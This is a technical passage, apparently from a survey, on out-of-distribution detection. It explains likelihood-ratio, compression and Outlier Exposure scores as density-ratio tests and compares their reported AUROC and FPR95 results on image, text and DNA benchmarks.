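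An invertible change of coordinates can change the densities of individual points even when the distribution is fixed in advance. Many models, including Glow, turn images into numbers that follow a standard bell curve. With at least two coordinates, a continuous, invertible map can swap the densities of two chosen points and leave the whole distribution unchanged. The map evens out the density in a small patch around the points, rotates the inside of the patch by half a turn, with less rotation towards the edge, and then reverses the first step.

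Image formats contain arbitrary choices that can mislead detectors, such as the camera's response to colour and the method of shrinking a picture to 32 × 32 pixels. These choices don't affect a density ratio, but the detector's designer has to specify what the outliers look like.

### A model of the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built such a ratio after encountering the problem in DNA. They wanted a classifier of bacteria to recognize when a fragment came from a kind of bacterium missing from its training data. The normal inputs were 250-letter fragments from ten genera discovered before 2011, and the outliers came from 60 genera discovered after 2016. They estimated the density with a recurrent network, which predicts each letter from the earlier ones. Using this density as the score gave an AUROC of 0.626.

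The density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies among bacteria from 16.5% to 75%. For clothing images it depended on the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. Ren and colleagues therefore supposed that an input has a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, which are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Their method tries to cancel the background without having to locate it:

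1. Train a density model on the normal inputs.
2. Make a copy of the training data and replace letters or pixel values at random positions with random ones. Each position changes with a fixed probability, usually 10% to 30%.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the altered copy, optionally with a penalty on large weights. Call its density q₀.
4. Score each input by log q₀(x) − log p(x), and flag high values.

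The random changes destroy meaningful patterns but leave overall statistics roughly intact. If both models fit the background equally well, q₀(x_B) and p(x_B) cancel, and the score compares only the meaningful parts.

A small example shows how much this can help. Suppose each normal input consists of ten independent N(0,1) numbers. Nine are background, where outliers have half the standard deviation, as simple images might. The tenth, s, follows N(2,1) in outliers. The low-density rule gets an AUROC of 0.31. If q₀ matches p on the background and has twice the standard deviation on s, the score becomes 3s²/8 − log 2, which ranks inputs by |s| and gets an AUROC of 0.855. The true ratio would exceed 0.97 because it would also use the difference in background.

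The measured AUROCs, with the better of the two ways of training q₀ in the ratio column, were:

| Normal inputs | Outliers | Low density | Ratio | Classifier, normal against altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.508 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria found later | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.635 |

The ratio improves greatly on density alone. On house numbers, the winning-class probability of an ordinary classifier already reached 0.910 and an average over 20 classifiers reached 0.946, though both methods need labels. On DNA, the ratio beat every competitor, the best of which scored 0.697.

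Ren and colleagues chose the rate of random changes using other known outliers, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The choice matters, since the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across nine settings in one validation run on clothing images. When they instead tuned on artificial outliers made by altering 2% of the pixels in normal images, the final AUROC on handwritten digits was still 0.958.

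The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't explain these results. Even with a perfect q₀, the score would only be the best detector of altered inputs, such as photographs with randomly changed pixels, and images of house numbers are nothing like those. *FLatS* therefore argues that the method is not a principled ratio test.

The classifier in the last column was trained to separate normal inputs from altered ones. With unlimited data it would estimate the same ratio, but on images it did no better than guessing. Ren and colleagues suggest that features useful for spotting altered inputs may not help detect real outliers. Random pixels are probably too easy to spot, as in the earlier comparison of images with noise, whereas the density models have to predict every pixel.

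### Compression as a stand-in

Serrà and colleagues investigated whether the complexity of images caused the failure. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the density under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. They then measured an image's complexity by L(x), its length after lossless compression. Over twelve datasets, the correlation between L(x) and the log-density was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

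Their score subtracts the compressed length from the negative log-density, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so S is the logarithm of a ratio with q(x) = 2^(−L(x)). The compressor acts as a general model of images, not specialized to any subject. If the trained model needs 2.4 bits per value for a simple image and the compressor needs 2.0, the score is 0.4 and the image looks like an outlier, even though its density is high.

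| Outliers, with CIFAR-10 as normal | Glow, low density | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, low density | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The value in the last row should be 0.5, because those images are normal. Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with the training images, so a model that overfits will score every new image as slightly unusual. This effect probably accounts for part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 with Glow. The score corrects the error on simple images but helps little when the outliers are photographs about as complex as the training images.

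### Every score is a ratio for some q

Zhang and Wischik collected methods like these and showed that each divides p by a different stand-in for the outlier density. Bishop's stand-in is a constant. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) used a network trained on a large collection of general images. M. Zhang, A. Zhang and McDonagh (2021) used a model that predicts each pixel from only a small neighbourhood around it, assuming that local texture is common to all photographs. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for a broken detector.

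The argument also extends to detectors that use a classifier's labels. Let H(x) be the entropy of the predicted classes, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Flagging inputs with high H(x) is then the ratio test for outliers whose density is proportional to e^(H(x)) p(x).

The same trick works for practically any score s, with q proportional to e^(s(x)) p(x). For example, the distance score |x| in the shifted example is the best test for outliers whose density has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1. So being able to write a score as a ratio isn't evidence that the score is good. The ratio shows which outliers the score suits, and a designer can judge whether to expect those outliers.

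*FLatS* applies the idea to text, using the features that a language model computes for each sentence. It takes an existing score, the distance from a sentence's features to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training set, and subtracts half of the corresponding distance to sentences from Wikipedia, which stand in for the outliers. The two distances are rough substitutes for negative log-densities, up to a constant. Because they are only rough, and because the second has a weight of one half, picked from five values, the difference is not an exact log-ratio.

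On four collections of user requests, with some types of request held out as outliers, the average FPR95 fell from 17.4% to 14.9%, and the AUROC rose on all four. The largest gain in AUROC was from 0.944 to 0.980 and the smallest from 0.997 to 0.998. The gains were modest because the distance to the training set already worked well in this feature space.

### Densities of a network's features

Järve and colleagues defend the density itself as a score. They attribute its failures to the use of pixels and argue that a low density is the right signal in a representation where outliers are spread evenly. To test this, they took image features from the layer before the output of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, on those features and used it to compute log-densities.

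With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the low-density rule reached an AUROC of 0.933 on house numbers, compared with less than 0.1 for the pixel models. The results on the OpenOOD benchmark, averaged over similar and dissimilar outlier sets, were more mixed:

| Normal data | Similar outliers, density | Best of six other scores | Dissimilar outliers, density | Best of six other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
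| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.837 | 0.638 | 0.939 |

On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the diffusion model's density was barely better than guessing at detecting similar outliers. A single bell curve fitted to the same features did better, with 0.709 and 0.772, so the diffusion model probably fitted them badly. Järve and colleagues suspect it was too small or needed more training. On CIFAR-100 they saw signs of overfitting, since test images had visibly different densities from training images.

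They did not check whether outliers are evenly spread in this feature space, and constructing a space where they are requires knowing q, as in the earlier example with a single number. The classifier also learned its features from class labels, which the pixel models did not have, so the good result on house numbers may come more from those features than from the density.

Features also lose information, because two different images can have the same features. If the classifier gives an outlier the same features as a normal photograph, neither a density nor a ratio computed from those features can tell them apart. For any p and q, the best detector that uses only the features can at most match the best detector on the pixels.

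## From 2018: what networks trained on auxiliary outliers estimate

Artificial outliers, such as photographs with randomly changed pixels, don't resemble the inputs a detector is likely to receive in use. In December 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Outlier Exposure, which instead trains on real images and sentences from other sources. It greatly improved detection of outliers absent from training, and many later methods build on it. But its score is not the density ratio, even for a perfectly trained network. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the score in 2022 and compared it with a discriminator that does estimate the ratio.

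### Outlier Exposure

Ordinary training of a classifier with K classes minimizes the negative log probability that the network gives to the correct class. Outlier Exposure adds a second term for auxiliary outliers, the average of the negative log probabilities of all K classes, which is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight of this term, λ, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the score is the probability of the top class, and a low value suggests an outlier.

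For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary outliers came from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, after the removal of every image that also appears in CIFAR. The researchers took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more passes through the data with the new term. They chose λ with a separate set of validation outliers. The AUROCs, averaged over the test outliers for each dataset, were:

| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
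|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes of photographs | Other ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365, photographs of scenes | Other ImageNet classes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

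The auxiliary outliers do not have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and outliers from CIFAR-100, the average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with thirty, and using more than fifty added almost nothing. A set of 50,000 images did nearly as well as a larger sample. Using normal images with added noise as outliers did not help, because the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern. Outliers from a generator network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training on real images raised it to 0.972.

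Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the idea to PixelCNN++, the density model that had assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They penalized the model whenever the log-density of a normal image did not exceed that of an auxiliary image by a fixed margin. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. After this training, the model's output ranks images but no longer estimates p, so the result does not show that the low-density rule works.

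### What a perfectly trained network outputs

Let P be the probability that x is in-distribution. (An earlier section used the same letter for the probability that x is an outlier.) In training, the outliers come from the auxiliary density q and have a total weight of λ relative to the normal inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x)) = 1 / (1 + λr(x)).

P falls as r rises, so flagging inputs with low P is equivalent to the ratio test against the auxiliary outliers. All scores in this section are likewise low for outliers.

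Lemma 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues states that p/q and P rank inputs identically for any λ > 0. The main text misprints the denominator of P as q(x) + λq(x), which would make the lemma trivial because the two scores would differ only by a constant factor. The appendix proof has the correct denominator, p(x) + λq(x).

Let p_k be the probability of class k given that x is in-distribution, and let c be the largest of these K probabilities. For an unambiguous photograph of a truck, c is close to 1. For a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, c may be 0.5. Four ways of training on auxiliary outliers combine P and c differently.

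**Discriminator.** A binary discriminator with the logistic loss outputs P, as in the earlier derivation. It doesn't use the class labels.

**Background class.** The designer adds a class K+1 for the auxiliary outliers and trains an ordinary classifier. Because the loss is proper, the best output is 1−P for the extra class and P p_k for each original class k. The score can then be either one minus the extra output, which equals P, or the largest of the other K outputs, which equals Pc.

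**Energy training.** The energy E of an input is the negative logarithm of the sum of e^(f_k), where the f_k are the network's K raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Training adds a squared penalty when a normal input has an energy above a level m_in, or an auxiliary outlier has an energy below a higher level m_out. Between the two levels, the expected penalty at x is proportional to

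P(E − m_in)² + (1−P)(m_out − E)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives E = P m_in + (1−P) m_out. For example, with m_in = −20 and m_out = −5, an input with P = 0.9 gets an energy of −18.5, and an input with P = 0.6 gets −14. The negative energy increases linearly with P, so it ranks inputs in the same order as P. Adding the same number to all K raw outputs changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so the best network can reach this energy without losing accuracy.

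**Outlier Exposure.** Let f_k now be the probability that the network gives to class k. The expected loss at x is proportional to

−P Σ p_k log f_k − (1−P) Σ (1/K) log f_k = −Σ [P p_k + (1−P)/K] log f_k.

The terms in square brackets add up to 1, and a sum of this form is smallest when each f_k equals its bracket. The top class therefore gets the probability

Pc + (1−P)/K = P(c − 1/K) + 1/K.

If c were 1 for every input, this score would increase with P, and all four methods would give the same detector. They differ when some inputs have ambiguous classes.

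### How the class probability changes the ranking

Suppose a network has K = 10 classes and is trained with equal weight on normal inputs and outliers. Input A is probably normal but hard to classify. Input B looks like one class but is more likely to be an auxiliary outlier.

| | P | c | Ratio r | Pc | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

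By the density ratio, B is six times as outlying as A. Outlier Exposure ranks A as more outlying because it gives A a lower score. If the outliers encountered in use have the same density as the auxiliary ones, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that this reversal makes detection worse. Ranking by the top probability of the background-class model also reverses the order.

The weight λ also affects the ranking under Outlier Exposure, but not the ranking by P. At λ = 3, both inputs in the example score 0.4, and at higher weights Outlier Exposure ranks them in the same order as the ratio. When λ is very small, P is close to 1 almost everywhere, so the score is close to c. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with weights from 0.1 to 2. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the average FPR95 of Outlier Exposure fell from 52.4% at the smallest weight to 33.3% at the largest. With CIFAR-10 it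 stayed between 14.3% and 16.2%. The formula roughly predicts this difference, since a CIFAR-100 classifier is much less confident in its classes than a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Outlier Exposure can fail completely on some inputs. For example, a classifier might have to identify the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph. Half of the photographs show the national side, and half show the common side, which is the same in every country. The auxiliary outliers are poker chips. For the common side c = 1/K, so the Outlier Exposure score P(c − 1/K) + 1/K equals 1/K whatever P is. Poker chips also get 1/K, because P = 0. Half of the normal inputs therefore tie with every outlier, and a perfectly trained network has an AUROC of 0.75, while the discriminator gets 1. The score Pc also separates the coins from the chips, because it is about 1/K for a common side and 0 for a chip.

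The score Pc is the ratio test for outliers with a density proportional to (p + λq)/c. This density mixes normal and auxiliary inputs, with the ambiguous ones overrepresented up to K times. A designer who uses the score is in effect preparing for ambiguous inputs as well as the auxiliary outliers.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the main variants on the same data to find out how much the choice of score matters. The normal data were CIFAR-10, and the auxiliary outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. All the networks had the same architecture. They were trained for 100 epochs, except the energy-trained network, which started from a trained classifier and took ten epochs.

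They trained the discriminator and the classifier as one network with K+1 outputs. The first K outputs classify normal images, and the last one estimates P. The two tasks share every layer except the output layer.

The seven unseen test sets were house numbers, photographs of classrooms, two kinds of noise, CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images and photographs of faces. An eighth set contained new OpenImages photographs, which resemble the training outliers and do not count in the average. The FPR95s were:

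| Method | Score | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Average, seven unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | c | 63.71% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 53.0% |
| Shared discriminator | P | 0.04% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 0.9% | 19.6% |
| Background class | P | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Energy training | P | 1.44% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| Background class | Pc | 1.65% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 6.3% | 16.5% |
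| Shared discriminator and classifier | Pc | 0.61% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 1.8% | 16.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | P(c−1/K)+1/K | 3.46% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 0.5% | 15.2% |

On outliers like those in training, the discriminator does best, as the lemma predicts. It accepts 0.04% of them, against 3.46% for Outlier Exposure. Only part of that gap comes from the formula, since the Outlier Exposure formula accepted 0.66% when the researchers applied it to the outputs of the shared network. The rest must come from how closely each training method approaches its optimum.

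Outlier Exposure detects CIFAR-100 images better than the discriminator does, mostly because of the class probability c. The shared network accepts 77.5% of these images when they are scored by P and 58.6% when they are scored by its classifier's top probability alone. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers accepts 60.4%, so training on nine million auxiliary photographs improved detection of these images by a few points at best.

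The two hardest sets, CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images, account for more than 90% of the average for both the discriminator and Outlier Exposure, because classrooms and noise are easy for both. Over five training runs, Outlier Exposure averaged 15.5% and the discriminator 20.5%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the gap is larger than the variation between runs. The background-class model with the score Pc averaged 16.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, too close to Outlier Exposure to distinguish the two with confidence.

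Which method does better depends on the data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set, the discriminator accepted 31.9% of outliers on average, and Outlier Exposure accepted 35.0%. On house numbers, the discriminator accepted 10.8% and Outlier Exposure 47.4%. The classifier labels only 77% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, so c is probably low for many normal photographs, which then look like outliers under any score that includes c. However, the discriminator accepted 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images, no better than flagging 5% of images at random.

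The discriminator was also slightly better when the auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, averaging 7.6% against 8.3%. It then accepted only 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% for Outlier Exposure. Since the CIFAR images come from the same collection, CIFAR-100 is nearly a sample of the training outliers. The main experiments used OpenImages because MIT has withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images, which contained offensive images.

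Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the FPR95 was 18.9% for the discriminator, 19.5% for Outlier Exposure and 18.4% for Pc from the shared network. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend Pc as the safest choice when little is known about the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that an extra class for outliers was less competitive than Outlier Exposure, but the later comparison does not support a general difference when both were trained equally.

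### Training the discriminator together with the classifier

Detection depends on whether the discriminator shares layers with the classifier, as well as on the score. On the CIFAR-10 task, a separate discriminator had an average FPR95 of 23.5%, against 19.6% for the shared one. Sharing also lowered the FPR95 from 53.0% to 29.3% when the classifier's top probability was the score, although the classifier's training loss included no term that lowers confidence on outliers. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, at 95.2% for the ordinary classifier and 95.3% for the shared network.

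Since the discriminator needs no class labels, it can also learn from unlabeled normal images, which have no obvious use in an ordinary Outlier Exposure loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure, trained on the labeled tenth, had an average FPR95 of 86.4% and a classification accuracy of 72.5%. The shared discriminator, trained on all the images, had an average FPR95 of 28.4%, and its network had a classification accuracy of 86.7%.

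### When the outliers in use are different

The discriminator's poor result on CIFAR-100 does not contradict the lemma, which covers only outliers from the density q used in training. For example, with p = N(0,1) and auxiliary outliers from q = N(2,1), the perfect discriminator ranks inputs by x and has an AUROC of 0.921. If the outliers at test time follow N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC falls to 0.079. It then usually ranks outliers as more normal than the normal inputs, and more training data from p and q would not change this.

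Suppose that half of the auxiliary outliers come from each side. The best score is then the distance |x|, by the earlier result on averaging over outlier distributions. Its AUROC is 0.855 on either side, while the best possible score for a known side reaches 0.921. Compared with training on right-side outliers alone, training on both sides lowers AUROC by 0.066 on the right and raises it by 0.776 on the left. This may be why diversity mattered so much in the experiments with Outlier Exposure. Even with the broader set, though, the score is worse than guessing on the nested outliers.

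Bitterwolf and colleagues produced a similar failure on images by using only house numbers as auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. The shared discriminator accepted 0% of new house numbers but an average of 73.0% of outliers from the other sets, compared with about 66% for an ordinary classifier. It accepted every image of uniform noise. Its AUROC on photographs of classrooms was 0.373, so it tended to rate them as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs. With the score Pc from the same network, the average fell to 46.3%.

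The class probability helps because it doesn't depend on the auxiliary outliers. Suppose the normal inputs belong to two equally common classes, N(−3,1) and N(3,1), and the auxiliary outliers follow N(8,1). The ratio r increases with x, so the discriminator ranks inputs by x. If the outliers encountered in use follow N(0, 0.5²), between the two classes, the discriminator does no better than guessing. But c is near one half at zero and near 1 at the class centres, so Pc detects these outliers with an AUROC of about 0.99. An outlier at −8 would have both c and P close to 1, so neither P nor Pc would flag it.

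Artificial outliers are usually even further from the ones encountered in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 against uniform noise. It separated the two perfectly but had an average AUROC of only 0.459 on seven other sets. The average was 0.588 when they trained against randomly altered photographs, which Ren and colleagues had used as the stand-in for outliers in their ratio of density models. With Ren's code and the recommended settings, the density ratio had an AUROC of only 0.126 on house numbers, where Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931. That discrepancy is a reason to treat the original result with caution.

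### When imperfect outliers are good enough

Auxiliary outliers can be very different from the real ones and still produce the best detector. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) studies when this happens, calling the available outliers the source and the outliers of interest the target. Under some technical conditions, a detector that is optimal for the source is also optimal for the target if every region that the source ratio flags is a region that the target ratio would flag at some threshold. The two ratios may have very different values as long as they rank inputs in the same order.

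In the shifted example, outliers from N(4,1) or N(1,1) work exactly as well as outliers from N(2,1), by the earlier result on one-sided shifts. Outliers with the right centre but the wrong spread work less well. If the auxiliary outliers follow N(2, 0.5²), the log-ratio is a constant plus 8x − 1.5x², which peaks at x = 2.67 and falls on both sides. A detector trained on them therefore ranks an input at 6 as more normal than an input at 0. Its AUROC against N(2,1) drops only slightly, from 0.921 to 0.914, but against N(4,1), which should be easier to detect, it drops from 0.998 to 0.826.

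If a region contains neither normal inputs nor auxiliary outliers, flagging or accepting it doesn't change the error rates in training, but target outliers may fall there. Kalan and Kpotufe therefore consider only detectors that flag every input with p(x) = 0. Neural networks don't automatically follow this rule. For example, the discriminator trained on house numbers accepted all uniform noise.

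Two sources that lead to the same best detector can require different amounts of data. In the shifted example, about 36% of samples from N(2,1) fall within 0.5 of the 5% cut-off at 1.645, but only 3% of samples from N(4,1) do, so most N(4,1) samples help little in locating the boundary. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent ρ. Roughly, if a detector's excess miss rate on the source is e, its excess miss rate on the target can be as large as a constant times e^(1/ρ).

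In one of their examples, target outliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and source outliers have density ρx^(ρ−1) on the same interval, so they are rare near 0 when ρ is large. The best detector flags the whole interval. A detector that mistakenly flags only inputs above 0.1 misses 10% of the target outliers. With ρ = 3, it misses only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the source outliers, so the mistake is hard to notice from source data.

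They proved a lower limit on the error that any method can guarantee for given sample sizes and a given exponent. They also constructed a procedure whose error matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the exponent as an input. It trains a detector on the source outliers, then adjusts it with whatever target outliers are available. The theory assumes a fixed set of detectors with limited flexibility, so it doesn't directly give error rates for large neural networks.

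### Normal images among the auxiliary outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from their auxiliary data, but a large web collection almost certainly contains other photographs of cats and trucks. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a benchmark whose auxiliary set explicitly includes normal images, so the method has to identify the outliers.

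For a discriminator, the mixing does not change the ideal ranking, for the same reason that a log of unlabeled inputs does not. If a share a of the auxiliary images follows p, the auxiliary density divided by p is a + (1−a)r. Under Outlier Exposure, the ranking does change. Substituting this expression for r in the formula for P shows that the mixed set has the same effect on the ranking as a clean one with the smaller weight

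λ′ = λ(1−a) / (1 + λa).

If half of the auxiliary images are normal and λ = 1, the effective weight is one third. The ranking then depends more on c and less on the difference between the two collections.

The two training sets may also differ in ways unrelated to their content. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the two sets of images with different interpolation methods let the discriminator reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything useful for detecting other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar effect in text, where detection improved significantly after they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal data. In both cases the network correctly learns the density ratio of the two training sets, but that ratio mostly reflects how the files were prepared.

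One response is to create outliers closer to the normal data. MixOE blends normal images with auxiliary ones and trains the network to give nearly uniform predictions on the blends. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE and compares it with the original method. The shifted example suggests that blends should not replace the original outliers entirely. The midpoint between a normal input and an outlier follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance ½. A discriminator trained against these midpoints treats inputs as less normal the closer they are to 2, so an input at 5 looks more normal than one at 0, and the AUROC against N(2,1) falls from 0.921 to 0.855. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave more weight to difficult outliers: detection improved on the hardest test sets but got slightly worse on noise.

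### Conflicts with classification

In the formula for Outlier Exposure, adding (1−P)/K to every class leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so a perfectly trained network predicts the same class with or without the extra term. Real networks can lose accuracy because the same layers are trained for both objectives.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues identified three sources of conflict in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022). The uniform target raises the output of any class whose probability is below 1/K, even though the outlier doesn't belong to that class. Training also pulls the features of outliers into the space between classes, where they can mix with the features of normal images. Finally, a class output measures the distance from a boundary, so it can be high for an input far from every normal example.

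They replaced the last layer with a Gaussian for each class and trained the network to push outliers away from the nearest class. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. They reported an FPR95 of 22.4% on CIFAR-100, 3.8 points lower than the best earlier result.

*AOE* (2026) also analyzes the uniform target and concludes that uniform labels narrow the gap between the confidence scores of normal inputs and outliers more than softened labels with a finite "temperature" do. With unlimited data and a flexible network, uniform labels give inputs that are certainly outliers the lowest possible top probability, 1/K. Any gain from other labels must therefore come from how real networks train.

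Outlier Exposure more clearly harms accuracy on images that change in style but keep their labels, like the blurred dog in the first section. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a standard image classifier with Outlier Exposure, and its accuracy on such images fell by more than 10% across the datasets. The paper attributes this drop to the training objective, which encourages uncertain predictions over a large set of inputs.

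### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The same paper found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from natural photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a small gain in AUPR, from 94.2% to 97.0%, in preliminary experiments with handwritten digits as the normal data. The two results concern different detection tasks, but together they suggest that the benefit depends on which datasets are paired.

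*BootOOD* (2025) objects that collected outliers may not cover the fine distinctions needed to detect outliers close to the normal classes. It instead generates artificial outliers from the features of normal images. The CIFAR-100 column in the earlier table supports the objection, but generated outliers have their own density, which may also differ from that of the outliers encountered in use.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* includes a classifier with an explicit outlier class and Outlier Exposure in its comparison on photographs of plant diseases. The classifier with the outlier class has six outputs, five for the plant classes and one for outliers, each with its own binary loss. The sixth output is therefore a discriminator that shares a network with a classifier, and its ideal value is 1−P. The paper calls this method an upper bound "of sorts" on what is achievable when the outliers are known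 and labeled in training. By the lemma, the score P is such an upper bound if the test outliers have the same density as the training outliers.

Results depend heavily on whether a benchmark lets the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps the two strictly apart, using auxiliary outliers far from the normal data when the test outliers are near it, and near ones when the test outliers are far. The paper describes the original Outlier Exposure as allowing partial overlap with the test outliers, although Hendrycks and colleagues kept their auxiliary data disjoint from the test sets. With overlap, a test would mostly reproduce the OpenImages column of the earlier table, where the discriminator accepts 0.04% of outliers, but the same network accepted 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images.
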